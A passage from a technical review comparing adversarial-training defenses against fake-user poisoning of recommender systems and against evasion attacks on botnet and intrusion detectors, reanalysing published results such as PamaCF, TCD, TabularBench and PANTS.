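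These attacks were also weak in absolute terms. Gowalla has 29,858 users, so the Rev attack used about 300 fake accounts to get each promoted item shown to roughly 73 genuine users, or about four fake accounts for each person reached. PamaCF reduced the number of genuine users reached to about 24. The table doesn't show how well the defenses would work against a much more effective attack.

The improvement in ordinary recommendations is clearer. On unattacked Gowalla data, matrix factorization without a defense placed 11.35% of users' held-out choices in the top 20. APR raised this to 13.06% and PamaCF to 13.48%. LightGCN started higher, at 12.54%, and gained less, reaching 12.71% with APR and 13.18% with PamaCF. Zhang and colleagues also report a 53% improvement in NDCG for matrix factorization, but the clean baseline is probably too low. Without a defense, NDCG was 7.16% on clean data and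 8.17% under the DP attack, and fake users are unlikely to improve rankings by 14%.

SharpCF's results show that better recommendations don't imply better protection. It raised the share of held-out choices in the top 20 to 13.20%, more than APR did, but promoted items reached more Gowalla users under all four attacks. Under the DP attack, the share of users reached rose from 0.201% to 0.303%, well outside the error bars.

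The tests also include a language model, LLM4Dec, but only to detect fake users, not to make recommendations. On MIND, LLM4Dec cut exposure under the bandwagon attack from 0.169% to 0.083%, and PamaCF cut it to 0.016%. These results don't carry over directly to recommenders built on language models. Such a recommender may read a user's history as text, and then it may have no separate user and item embeddings for APR or PamaCF to perturb.

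### Why shifting embeddings might help

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation using a recommender with a single item. Each of n genuine users either likes the item (r = 1) or dislikes it (r = −1). Each user's embedding p comes from a normal distribution centred on rμ, where μ is a fixed average taste, and the item's embedding q starts as the average of rp over all users. The model predicts a like if p · q is positive and a dislike otherwise. An attacker shifts the average by adding fake users, whose embeddings can take any values up to a limit.

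The theorem compares two ways of continuing after some ordinary training. If the next epoch (a full pass through the data) is adversarial, the chance of predicting a genuine user's rating wrongly is lower than if the next epoch is ordinary. This is true with and without fake users, on two conditions. The average taste must be much larger than the spread of users around it, and the perturbation must satisfy

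$$\varepsilon < \frac{\min(\|p\|, \|\mu\|)}{\eta\lambda}$$

where η is the learning rate. Two further theorems bound the improvement in each epoch, and the bounds rise with ε as long as it stays under this limit. That is the reason for giving each user as large a perturbation as the user's embedding can tolerate.

Writing out one training step makes the result easier to judge. Under the loss that Zhang and colleagues assume, an adversarial step changes a user's embedding to

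$$p_{\text{new}} = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda\varepsilon}{\|p\|}\Big)\,p \;+\; \eta(1+\lambda)\,r\,q$$

An ordinary step gives p + ηrq. The adversarial step shrinks the old embedding slightly and moves 1 + λ times as far in the direction that fits the rating. With η = 0.01, λ = 1, ε = 0.9 and an embedding of length 4, the embedding shrinks by about 0.2% and the move is twice as long. The move would still be longer if ε were almost zero, and a developer could get the same longer move by raising the learning rate. Most of the advantage in a single epoch therefore seems to have little to do with the perturbation in this model.

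The limit on ε is also far too loose to guide practice. In the same example, the user's embedding would allow an ε of up to 400, but the experiments tested values only up to 1.0, and recommendations were best between 0.7 and 0.9. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other factors affect the limit in real training and list the simplified recommender as a limitation. They also treat robustness as a low rate of wrong predictions. This is a weakness because a method can improve recommendations for genuine users and still let more promoted items through, as SharpCF did.

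The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for the defenses and the undefended models, so a longer training step alone is unlikely to explain PamaCF's advantage.

### A stronger attack on MovieLens-1M

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether defenses work against a newer attack. Its method, SharpAP, adds to existing attacks to make their fake profiles more effective against recommenders whose design the attacker doesn't know. The attacker does know the real users' interactions, and adds one fake user for every 100 real ones.

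One set of tests used film ratings from MovieLens-1M and an attacker who wants to promote five popular films to women but not to men. The measure is

$$D@10 = H_{\text{women}}@10 - H_{\text{men}}@10$$

where H@10 is the share of a group's members who find at least one of the five films in their top ten. A higher value means a more successful attack. For the BPR recommender, D@10 was already 0.0112 without an attack, because some of the films appealed more to women anyway.

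The table compares the defenses PCA, APT, and PamaCF. PCA looks for fake users and removes them before training. The last column shows the share of the increase above 0.0112 that PamaCF removed.

| Attack on BPR | No defense | PCA | APT | PamaCF | Increase removed by PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | 0.0153 | 0.0136 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 73% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | 0.0362 | 0.0254 | 0.0279 | 0.0234 | 51% |
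| RAPU | 0.0164 | 0.0143 | 0.0136 | 0.0128 | 69% |
| RAPU with SharpAP | 0.0337 | 0.0271 | 0.0224 | 0.0207 | 58% |
| DADA | 0.0266 | 0.0253 | 0.0248 | 0.0211 | 36% |
| DADA with SharpAP | 0.0421 | 0.0322 | 0.0345 | 0.0304 | 38% |

Every defense lowered D@10 in every test, and PamaCF lowered it most. From a starting value of 0.0112, the older version of RevAdv raised D@10 to 0.0153 with no defense, while the newer version, which adds SharpAP, raised it to 0.0234 even against PamaCF. With no defense, SharpAP made the increase about six times as large. PamaCF removed half of that larger increase, but the rest was still three times the increase from the older attack with no defense.

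PamaCF is probably more effective than the raw scores make it look. It reduces D@10 by 35%, from 0.0362 to 0.0234, but 0.0112 was there before the attack, and a defense against fake users shouldn't be expected to remove that part. The 51% in the table is the reduction after subtracting this 0.0112 from both scores. Xie and colleagues don't give D@10 for the defended models without an attack, so the true figure will be different if PamaCF changes the ordinary gap between women and men.

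The effect is small when counted in people. The dataset has 1,705 women and 4,309 men, and the attacker used 60 fake accounts. If the men's recommendations stayed the same, the newer RevAdv attack reached about 43 additional women without a defense and 21 with PamaCF.

The results were similar for LightGCN, where PamaCF removed 36% to 76% of the increase. Xie and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at all users. PamaCF again did best in most cases, though APT was slightly ahead against two of the older attacks on BPR. Those differences are probably too small to mean much (0.0113 versus 0.0119 in one case).

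### Where adversarial training barely helped

The least favourable results for adversarial training come from Wang, Lian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense*. Their own defense, TCD, trains three recommenders together. When two of them predict the same star rating for a film that a user hasn't rated, TCD adds that rating to the third one's training data. This is meant to dilute the influence of fake profiles, on the assumption that genuine users' tastes are consistent enough for the models to agree on. TCD doesn't need to delete any profiles, so it avoids removing genuine users by mistake.

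The table shows the share of users whose top 50 recommendations included a promoted film under TNA, an attack that optimizes its fake profiles. Fake users made up 3% of the user base.

| Dataset and promoted films | No attack | No defense | Adversarial training | TCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust, random | 0.163 | 0.546 | 0.535 | 0.409 |
| FilmTrust, unpopular | 0.000 | 0.428 | 0.425 | 0.042 |
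| MovieLens-100k, random | 0.024 | 0.236 | 0.241 | 0.033 |
| MovieLens-100k, unpopular | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.362 | 0.002 |
| MovieLens-1M, random | 0.000 | 0.262 | 0.166 | 0.004 |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.853 | 0.027 |

Adversarial training substantially reduced the damage only for randomly chosen films on MovieLens-1M, where it removed 37%. Elsewhere it removed 3% or less, and on MovieLens-100k it increased the damage. Wang and colleagues also found that, on FilmTrust and MovieLens-100k, adversarial training only slightly reduced how far the attack moved unpopular films up users' rankings.

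FilmTrust, with 796 users, was a difficult dataset for TCD too. TCD removed 36% of the damage to randomly chosen films there, compared with 96% on MovieLens-100k. It also did somewhat worse than usual against the two simplest attacks when they promoted unpopular films. Wang and colleagues suspect that the dataset is too small to represent real data, and that this favours adversarial training over TCD. Some FilmTrust results are little help in judging any defense, because the attack failed. For example, the "average" attack lowered the exposure of randomly chosen films from 0.162 to 0.101 with no defense in place.

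Differences in set-up could explain why adversarial training did so much worse here than in the PamaCF tests. Wang and colleagues trained their models to predict star ratings, while APR and PamaCF train on the order of items. They also fixed the perturbation at 0.03 as a compromise between robustness and ordinary performance, while Zhang and colleagues searched between 0.1 and 1.0. A larger perturbation might have protected better, but ordinary performance had already fallen. Under the TNA attack on MovieLens-1M, the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top 50 was 7.5% without a defense and 5.4% with adversarial training. Adversarial training also reduces ordinary performance on images.

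Attack strength is another likely reason. TNA put unpopular films in the top 50 for 87% of MovieLens-1M users. Xie and colleagues used the same dataset but counted only five-star ratings. In their tests, RevAdv put an unpopular film in the top 20 for just 0.4% of users when the recommender was BPR. The two studies differ in the attack, the number of fake users and the length of the list, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Still, halving a 0.4% effect is a much easier test of a defense than countering an attack that reaches 87% of users.

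### Attackers who know the defense

Adaptive attacks have lowered the scores of several image defenses but are rare in tests with fake users. Zhang et al., Wang et al., and Xie et al. report none, so PamaCF and TCD have been tested only against attacks that don't account for them. SharpAP is a stronger attack, but it doesn't tailor its fake profiles to the defense either.

The exception is VAT, for which *Improving the Shortest Plank* reports results against a version of the DP attack adapted to the defense, on Gowalla with matrix factorization. The adapted attack got the promoted items to 0.033% of users, compared with 0.028% for the ordinary DP attack and 0.201% without a defense. VAT still prevented 84% of the damage, and the difference between the two attacks is within the error bars. The paper says that VAT performs better against the adapted attack, but this is true only of its lead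 over the next-best defense, which let the items reach 0.049% of users.

This is encouraging, although DP was the easiest of the four attacks to defend against on Gowalla. Plain APR had already cut its effect by 83% while failing against the other three. The Rev attack, which did more damage against VAT, would have been a harder test. The paper left it out on the grounds that Rev depends too closely on the recommender's loss function to be adapted. The PORE certificate, by contrast, holds even against an attacker who knows the defense, though it doesn't cover item promotion.

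## Intrusion detectors hardened with image-style attacks

A developer can use adversarial training with PGD almost unchanged on a NIDS, but real packets could not produce most of the altered rows that PGD generates. A detector trained on these rows might still miss feasible attacks after learning to resist impossible ones.

### Botnet detectors trained on impossible traffic

Dyrmishi and colleagues trained detectors on examples that could not occur in practice, then attacked them with realistic ones to see whether the training had helped. Realistic attacks are slow to run and difficult to build, so defenders would save a lot of effort if unrealistic ones were good enough for training.

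The data came from the CTU-13 botnet dataset (a botnet is a group of infected machines under an attacker's control). Each row has 756 features that summarize the packets, bytes and connection times on a list of common ports. Fewer than 1% of the rows were botnet traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a neural network for each of three botnets, Neris, Rbot and Virut.

The test attack was FENCE, which Alesia Chernikova and Alina Oprea designed for domains where features must obey rules. It groups features that depend on each other, such as total bytes, number of connections and bytes per connection, into families. At each step it changes the feature with the largest gradient, then recalculates the rest of that feature's family to keep the row consistent.

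PGD and FENCE had the same L2 budget of 12, with each feature measured in standard deviations. Both took 5 steps during training, and FENCE took 100 in the final test. The PGD variant stopped as soon as it fooled the model, which was meant to preserve performance on clean data. Dyrmishi and colleagues checked the resulting examples against known rules for the dataset and found that all of the FENCE examples obeyed them but none of the PGD examples did.

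The table gives robust accuracy on botnet rows under FENCE. ROC AUC measures clean performance. It is the probability, in percent, that the detector scores a random botnet row higher than a random normal one, so guessing gets 50.

| Botnet | AUC, no defense | AUC, PGD training | AUC, FENCE training | Robust accuracy, no defense | Robust accuracy, PGD or FENCE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 97.54 | 97.30 | 96.61 | 0.00% | 100% |
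| Rbot | 63.52 | 63.52 | 59.64 | 84.85% | 100% |
| Virut | 79.96 | 78.75 | 71.91 | 70.84% | 100% |

FENCE always evaded the undefended Neris detector and never evaded the PGD-trained one. Training on impossible examples protected as well as training on FENCE itself, and it did less harm to clean performance. It cost at most 1.2 points of AUC, while FENCE training cost up to 8. PGD also runs much faster. (The paper's discussion gives slightly lower gains than its table, such as 96% for PGD, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.)

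The Neris result is the strongest counterexample to the idea that image defenses generally fail outside images. PGD training removed all of the damage from the FENCE attack on Neris, compared with about 73% for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. However, FENCE is a single attack, while the CIFAR-10 figure comes from AutoAttack, which combines several.

### Why the impossible examples helped

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the success to similarities between the two kinds of example. One is the direction of the changes, which they measured with cosine similarity. A value of 1 means that two changes point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The average was 0.88 for Neris, 0.97 for Rbot and 0.90 for Virut.

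The attacks also exploited the same weakness. Both changed the number of bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic, more than any other feature. PGD made mostly small changes to every feature it was allowed to change, while FENCE made large changes to only two. PGD might also change the byte count without adjusting the packet count, which would produce impossible traffic, while FENCE adjusts both. If both attacks work mainly through the byte count, a detector that learns to rely on it less will resist both.

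Their third explanation, that the attacks are similarly aggressive, is less convincing. They define aggressiveness as the distance an attack moves a row, divided by the distance to the nearest normal row that the detector classifies correctly. For Neris this was 0.12 with PGD and 0.49 with FENCE, so FENCE moved rows about four times as far. The ratio between the two attacks was similar for Virut, and their values were close only for Rbot.

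The shared budget is a simpler explanation. FENCE could move a row by at most 12, so all its examples lay inside the norm ball that PGD searched, and a detector that resisted every change within the ball would resist them too. The ball was also large enough to let one feature change by 12 standard deviations, or all 432 features under the attacker's influence change by 0.58 each. When the budget is small, an extra packet that is easy to send can lie just outside the ball, but this problem would matter much less here.

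This can't be the full explanation either, because PGD stopped early and its examples stayed close to the original rows, yet the protection evidently extended further. Results against PGD itself would have shown whether the hardened detectors resisted attacks throughout the ball, but Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report them.

### The same approach on text and malware

The same paper repeats the test on text classifiers and on a detector of malicious Windows programs, with much worse results. The training attack for text was DeepWordBug, which takes little compute and inserts typos. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. A spelling and grammar checker caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but 7.31% of TextFooler's.

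For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits a program and runs it to check that it still works. This takes one to two minutes per program. The table gives robust accuracy after training on examples that take little compute to generate (DeepWordBug for text, PGD for malware) and on realistic ones (TextFooler for text, AIMED for malware).

| Task and test attack | No defense | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
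|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News articles, TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| News articles, PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

On text, unrealistic examples brought 12% to 56% of the improvement that realistic ones did, and on malware they brought 3%. Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the text classifiers for up to 20 rounds instead of 5 and gave the malware detector 6,000 unrealistic examples instead of 1,500, but neither change brought a clear gain.

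The text results also weaken the explanation for the botnet success. The typing errors and synonyms moved sentences in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets measured, and over almost equal distances. By these measures, they matched at least as well as the attacks on Neris, yet the protection was partial. The text and botnet cases differed in coverage. The synonym attacks reached a wider range of sentences, many in regions the typing errors never reached, whereas FENCE depended heavily on a feature that PGD had also found.

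The malware experiment included MoEvA2, an attack that obeys known rules about program features. All its examples satisfied the rules, but training on them slightly lowered robust accuracy, from 76.25% to 75.75%. Examples that obey the rules therefore did not help the malware detector, even though examples that break every rule protected the botnet detectors. Whether the training examples are feasible seems to matter less than whether they include the changes a real attacker makes. AIMED's changes were much larger, with an aggressiveness of 42.26 against 0.02 for both PGD and MoEvA2, and they pointed in quite different directions (a cosine similarity of 0.39).

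PGD was also at a disadvantage in the malware test because the detector was a random forest, which has no gradient. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore made the PGD examples against a separate neural network, and these examples may not have been difficult for the forest to begin with. This disadvantage can't explain the failure of MoEvA2, which doesn't need gradients.

### What the botnet test leaves open

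FENCE follows gradients and concentrates on a few features, so a detector could resist FENCE and remain vulnerable to an attack that explores other changes. The slower search by Simonetto and colleagues would have been a good second test, since it found valid adversarial examples for an undefended CTU-13 network in every case, but nobody ran it on these hardened detectors. Every hardened model scored 100%, so the experiment can't show whether PGD or FENCE training gives the stronger defense.

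The Rbot result means little for a second reason. The attack starts only from botnet traffic the detector has already caught, so 100% means that none of this traffic escaped. With an AUC of 63.52, the detector ranks a botnet row above a normal one less than two thirds of the time, so at any useful threshold it would miss much of the botnet traffic before an attacker changed anything. Virut, with an AUC of about 79, is a moderate case. Only Neris combines good detection on clean traffic with a large improvement.

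Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack on botnet detectors that edits the traffic itself. FENCE's rows satisfy the rules and are designed so that an attacker can turn them back into traffic, but the experiment didn't include sending any of that traffic.

### A stronger attack on the Neris data

TabularBench, a benchmark for models that take rows of features as input, is a harder test. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, modelled it on RobustBench and used it to compare more than 200 models on five tasks, including one that uses the Neris data from CTU-13.

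The benchmark's attack is the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023). Like AutoAttack, it combines several methods. One is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and treats broken rules as part of the loss. Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when the row obeys it. For the rule that total bytes equal packets times mean size, the penalty is

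$$|\,\text{bytes} - \text{packets} \times \text{mean size}\,|$$

A row with 6,000 bytes, 10 packets and a mean of 620 would have a penalty of 200, and the attack follows the penalty's gradient to repair the row. The other method is MOEVA, the slower search mentioned above, which mixes and mutates candidate rows for 100 generations. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used CAA because CAA subsumed the other attacks available at the time.

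The table shows the share of botnet rows that five kinds of neural network detected, with and without the attack. The attack's L2 budget was 0.5, which isn't directly comparable with the budget of 12 above because the two studies may scale features differently.

| Network | No defense, no attack | No defense, CAA | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
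| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Adversarial training worked about as well for VIME as it did for Dyrmishi and colleagues. It removed 98% of the attack's damage with no loss of detection on unaltered traffic. The training used an attack that takes account of the rules, so the result supports the min-max recipe more than it supports training on impossible examples.

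Defenses could not improve the robustness of TabTransformer and STG, because the attack had no effect on either model even without a defense. Their results on clean data suggest why. The published percentages imply a test set with 407 botnet rows. Both models detected 388 of them and raised 7 false alarms, as did several others trained on extra synthetic data. Models with such different designs would be unlikely to reach identical counts unless they had found the same simple clue in the data. If the attacker can't change that clue, or can't change it enough within the attack budget, the detector will look robust, but it might not on another computer network where the clue is missing.

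### How rare botnet traffic distorts the scores

TabularBench measures robust accuracy only on botnet rows. This suits a threat model in which the attacker wants malicious traffic to pass, but it doesn't count false alarms, and 99.3% of the rows are normal. After training on synthetic rows from two of the generators, VIME flagged every row as botnet traffic and so had a robust accuracy of 100%.

Ordinary accuracy can be high even when a detector catches almost no attacks. The adversarially trained TabNet classified 99.3% of all rows correctly because it labeled almost everything normal. It flagged two rows in the entire test set, and only one was botnet traffic.

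A 2024 copy of the leaderboard, filtered to STG networks, shows how misleading the ranking can be. The published recall and precision are enough to calculate the number of false alarms among about 55,000 normal rows.

| STG network | Robust accuracy | Botnet rows detected, no attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, TVAE synthetic data | 98.3% | 400 | about 31,000 |
| Ordinary training, TVAE synthetic data | 96.1% | 392 | about 6,000 |
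| Adversarial training, CTGAN synthetic data | 96.0% | 391 | about 3,900 |
| Ordinary training, no synthetic data | 95.3% | 388 | 7 |

The top entry detects 12 more botnet rows than the undefended network but flags more than half of all normal traffic, so no operator would choose it. The leaderboard's ranking by robust accuracy hides this problem, though a careful reader can see it in the other measures listed, such as precision.

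Some of these failures may only require a different threshold. The top STG entry still had an AUC of 98.1, and the adversarially trained TabNet had 97.8, so both still scored botnet rows above normal ones in most cases. Their alarm threshold was in the wrong place. An operator could move it, though robust accuracy might then be quite different. TabNet's collapse therefore doesn't show that adversarial training destroys its ability to recognize botnets. Adversarial training also led TabNet to approve or reject nearly everything on the benchmark's credit and hospital data, so the collapse isn't specific to network traffic.

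Synthetic data, which brought much of the recent progress on images, had erratic effects here. Simonetto and colleagues produced a hundred synthetic rows for every real one, using five published generators and a simple method that mixes pairs of rows. Without adversarial training, one generator raised VIME's robust accuracy on the botnet data from 40.8% to 67.0%, and another lowered it to 22.9%. To explain similar collapses on the credit data, they compared rows from a harmful generator with rows from harmless ones and found no evident difference.

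### What 360 rules do to an attack

The botnet data come with 360 rules. Some prevent the attacker from reducing the number of connections, and others reflect network limits, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. TabularBench counts an altered row that breaks any rule as a failed attack and restores the original. With so many rules, an attack that ignores them almost never succeeds.

| Network, ordinary training | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that obeys the rules |
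|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

On the botnet data, every normally trained network has the same score under an unconstrained attack as on clean inputs, so the unconstrained score gives no information about robustness. An evaluator who relied on it would rank TabNet above VIME, although the constrained attack evades TabNet every time.

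Simonetto and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, networks' scores under unconstrained attacks didn't reliably predict their scores under constrained ones. The correlation was 0.22 on the botnet data and 0.15 on the credit data, neither statistically significant, but 0.62 on the hospital data.

After adversarial training, the correlation rose to 0.76 on the credit data and 0.91 on the hospital data. This is expected if the defense works, because a network that loses little accuracy under either attack scores close to its clean accuracy on both, so the two scores rise and fall together. Collapsed networks strengthen the correlation further, because one that flags everything scores 100% on every test and one that flags nothing scores zero. So a high correlation doesn't make the unconstrained attack a safe substitute, even for hardened models.

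Other studies count impossible rows as successful attacks, which biases the score in the opposite direction. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) applies PGD and its one-step version directly to normalized features of traffic from connected household and office devices. At a budget of 0.01, a random forest's accuracy fell 73 points from 99.98%, while a convolutional network kept 95.5%. The features include encoded flow identifiers and protocol numbers, which can only take whole values, so part of the forest's drop may come from changes that could not occur in real traffic. Scores like these can't be compared with TabularBench's unconstrained ones, even when both are reported as robust accuracy.

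### Partial protection on other datasets

*Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) reports the least encouraging result. The study used UNSW-NB15, a dataset of simulated attacks and normal traffic, and IoT-23, which contains traffic from infected devices. Adversarial training made most of the detectors more robust against unconstrained attacks but gave only "some resilience" against constrained ones.

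Three of the four kinds of constraint are the usual ones: fixed features, permitted values and relations between features. The fourth requires altered features to keep roughly the same average and spread as the originals. This is a precaution to keep the attacker's traffic from standing out, not a rule that network traffic must follow.

The constraints weakened the attacks considerably before any defense was applied. On UNSW-NB15, the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 99.3% to 42.2%. The success rate of DeepFool, which looks for the shortest way across the detector's decision boundary, fell to almost zero on UNSW-NB15 and from about 95% to 34% on IoT-23. Adversarial training can't add much where an attack already fails, so part of its weaker benefit may reflect there being less damage to remove. This wouldn't explain a weak result against Carlini–Wagner, which still succeeded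 fairly often.

In *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion about the constraints, partly on the same data. The paper revises their earlier study of NSL-KDD and adds UNSW-NB15. Attacks that obey the constraints succeed over 95% of the time on both datasets.

The difference probably comes from when each attack applies the rules, as in the earlier CTU-13 tests with a solver and a search. Alhussien and colleagues corrected their adversarial examples after generating them, and even then only 76% to 81% of the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool examples were valid. Sheatsley and colleagues built the rules into the search. Their rules were also looser and didn't require the attacker to preserve averages.

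Sheatsley and colleagues also attacked detectors that the attacker couldn't inspect. Examples made against one model fooled others, trained on separate data, up to 93% of the time. With a single precomputed change applied to many rows, the rate reached 100%. A defender therefore can't rely on the traffic rules or on keeping the model secret. The models had no adversarial training, so these experiments show why a defense is needed but don't test one.

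### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement disappears when each result is compared with its own undefended baseline under the same attack. Adversarial training had a large effect where a rule-abiding attack did serious damage to an otherwise good detector, as with the Neris network and VIME. It had little effect on TabTransformer and STG because the attack did no damage. Results on TabularBench's phishing task are less extreme. The task has only 14 rules and equal numbers of harmful and harmless web addresses, so neither problem with the botnet data is as severe. CAA reduced TabTransformer's detection rate from 93.6% to 8.9% without a defense and from 93.9% to 56.7% with adversarial training. The defense removed 56% of the damage, which is useful but far from the near-perfect results on botnets.

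The attack's budget explains another part. On the malware data that Dyrmishi and colleagues prepared, TabularBench's normally trained networks lost at most two points to CAA. But AIMED, which edits actual programs, evaded the undefended random forest in about 24% of cases. The models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but AIMED's changes were also far larger than a small budget would allow. Similarly, the 95% scores on CTU-13's botnet traffic show resistance to changes within a fairly small distance, but an attacker who can add a lot of harmless-looking traffic may not need to stay within it.

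For an operator, training on PGD examples is worth trying, especially since it takes little compute and did little harm to detection on unmodified traffic in the Neris experiment. It shouldn't count as a proven defense until the detector has also been tested against a search for evasions that obeys the traffic rules, with a budget based on an attacker's realistic resources and a fixed limit on false alarms. None of these studies combined all of these conditions.

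## Traffic-specific training and simpler models compared with the image recipe

Training on PGD-generated rows that real traffic could not produce was enough to protect the Neris botnet detector, and it barely affected clean performance. But it lowered accuracy when Jin and Apostolaki tried it on other kinds of traffic. Their alternative, PANTS, trains on packet sequences that an attacker could send. Other researchers have tried smaller networks, voting among several detectors, and alarms triggered by an attacker's probing.

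### Training on packets that could exist

Jin and Apostolaki presented PANTS at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They tested it on three tasks: telling VPN traffic from other encrypted traffic, identifying which of 18 mobile apps produced a flow, and estimating the resolution of a video call from its packets. None of these tasks involves detecting malicious traffic, so the results apply to intrusion detection only by analogy. A typical attacker here is an app developer who disguises the app's traffic as a game's to get a faster route.

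For each task, they trained a small neural network and a random forest on summary statistics, and a transformer and a convolutional network on the first 400 packets. An attacker at one end of the connection may delay packets by up to 20% of the flow's duration, pad up to 20% of them, and add up to 20 dummy packets. An attacker in the middle of the network may only delay packets.

PANTS starts with PGD, or with a method that estimates gradients if the model has none. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of logical conditions, to look for real packets that match the resulting features. The list always includes the attacker's limits and the network's rules. PANTS adds the adversarial feature values to the list one at a time, starting with the feature that PGD changed most. If the solver finds no matching packets, PANTS drops that value and tries the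 next. Finally, it recomputes the features from the packets and checks whether they fool the classifier.

Suppose a flow has three packets of 400, 1,000 and 400 bytes, with gaps of 20, 30 and 50 milliseconds before them. The attacker sends the first and third packets. PGD's row has a largest gap of 45 ms, a mean gap of 40 ms and a mean size of 700 bytes. The attacker can only lengthen gaps, and one is already 50 ms, so PANTS drops the first value. If d is the delay and b the padding added to each of the attacker's packets, the other two values require

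$$\frac{100 + d_1 + d_3}{3} = 40, \qquad d_1 + d_3 \le 20, \qquad \frac{1800 + b_1 + b_3}{3} = 700$$

A total delay of 20 ms and 300 bytes of padding satisfy all three conditions. If values cannot be dropped, a repaired row may no longer fool the model, as in the solver test by Simonetto and colleagues.

When the app classifiers had no defense, the attacker at the end of the connection succeeded on 81% of flows against the small neural network, 94% against the convolutional network and almost 100% against the transformer. The median success rate across all tasks, models and attackers was 35%.

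### What the 52.7% gain measures

Ordinary PGD training replaces each training example with an altered one at every step. Jin and Apostolaki instead train a model normally, attack it, add the altered flows to the original data, continue training, and repeat. They compared the two procedures on app identification.

| Training | More robust to feasible attacks? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD examples replace the originals | Yes | Lower |
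| PGD examples added | No | Kept |
| PANTS examples added | Yes | Kept |

Jin and Apostolaki plot the accuracy lost under ordinary PGD training but don't state its size. Adding adversarial examples to the training data, instead of replacing the original examples with them, seems to have preserved accuracy, since accuracy held with both feasible and infeasible examples. With that procedure, only the feasible examples improved robustness. But ordinary PGD training also helped against feasible attacks, as it did for the botnet detectors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that training on infeasible examples lowers accuracy without much gain in robustness. Jin and Apostolaki didn't try PANTS examples in the ordinary procedure, so it is unclear how much accuracy feasible examples would preserve there.

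PANTS training improves robustness by 52.7% compared with undefended models. This is the mean of three averages: 57.7% against PANTS itself, 50.0% against Amoeba and 50.5% against BAP. Amoeba learns by trial and error how to alter packets, and BAP trains a network to generate the alterations.

Jin and Apostolaki don't give a formula for the improvement, but it is almost certainly the relative drop in the attack's success rate. BAP's median success rate against undefended models was only 10.3%, so an average drop of 50 percentage points is hardly possible. If 80% of attacks succeeded before, a 52.7% improvement would leave about 38% succeeding.

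PANTS training used no examples from Amoeba or BAP, which makes the gains against them more convincing. Jin and Apostolaki trained a new Amoeba agent against each hardened model, so the attacker could adapt to it. They also tested two of the app classifiers against attackers with abilities that the training had not covered. One could delay, pad and add twice as much as the attacker assumed in training, and could also split packets. Against that attacker, the hardened small neural network was still 72% more robust than the undefended one.

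The claim that accuracy doesn't fall is roughly right. The best accuracy among the four models fell by less than one percentage point on every task. The lowest accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.0% for apps and from 89.0% to 86.0% for VPN traffic.

Adding the same amount of ordinary synthetic traffic hardly improved the app classifiers' robustness, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. One drawback of PANTS is its computing time, since it generates about 1.7 examples per second, or 100,000 in roughly 16 hours. To use it for intrusion detection, a developer would also have to write conditions that keep an attack harmful, which may be harder than limiting the delay in a video call.

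### Network depth on traffic and on images

Using a smaller network may be a much simpler way to gain robustness. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of simulated intrusions, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They attacked the networks for both datasets with FGSM, a one-step method. The table shows the share of malicious flows detected and the share of digits classified correctly.

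| Hidden layers | Traffic, no attack | Traffic, ε = 0.06 | Traffic, ε = 0.1 | Digits, no attack | Digits, ε = 0.06 | Digits, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 70.0% | 88.3% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 97.8% | 53.3% | 88.9% | 64.9% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 28.5% | 87.4% | 63.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 95.4% | 32.5% | 90.7% | 64.2% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 89.5% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

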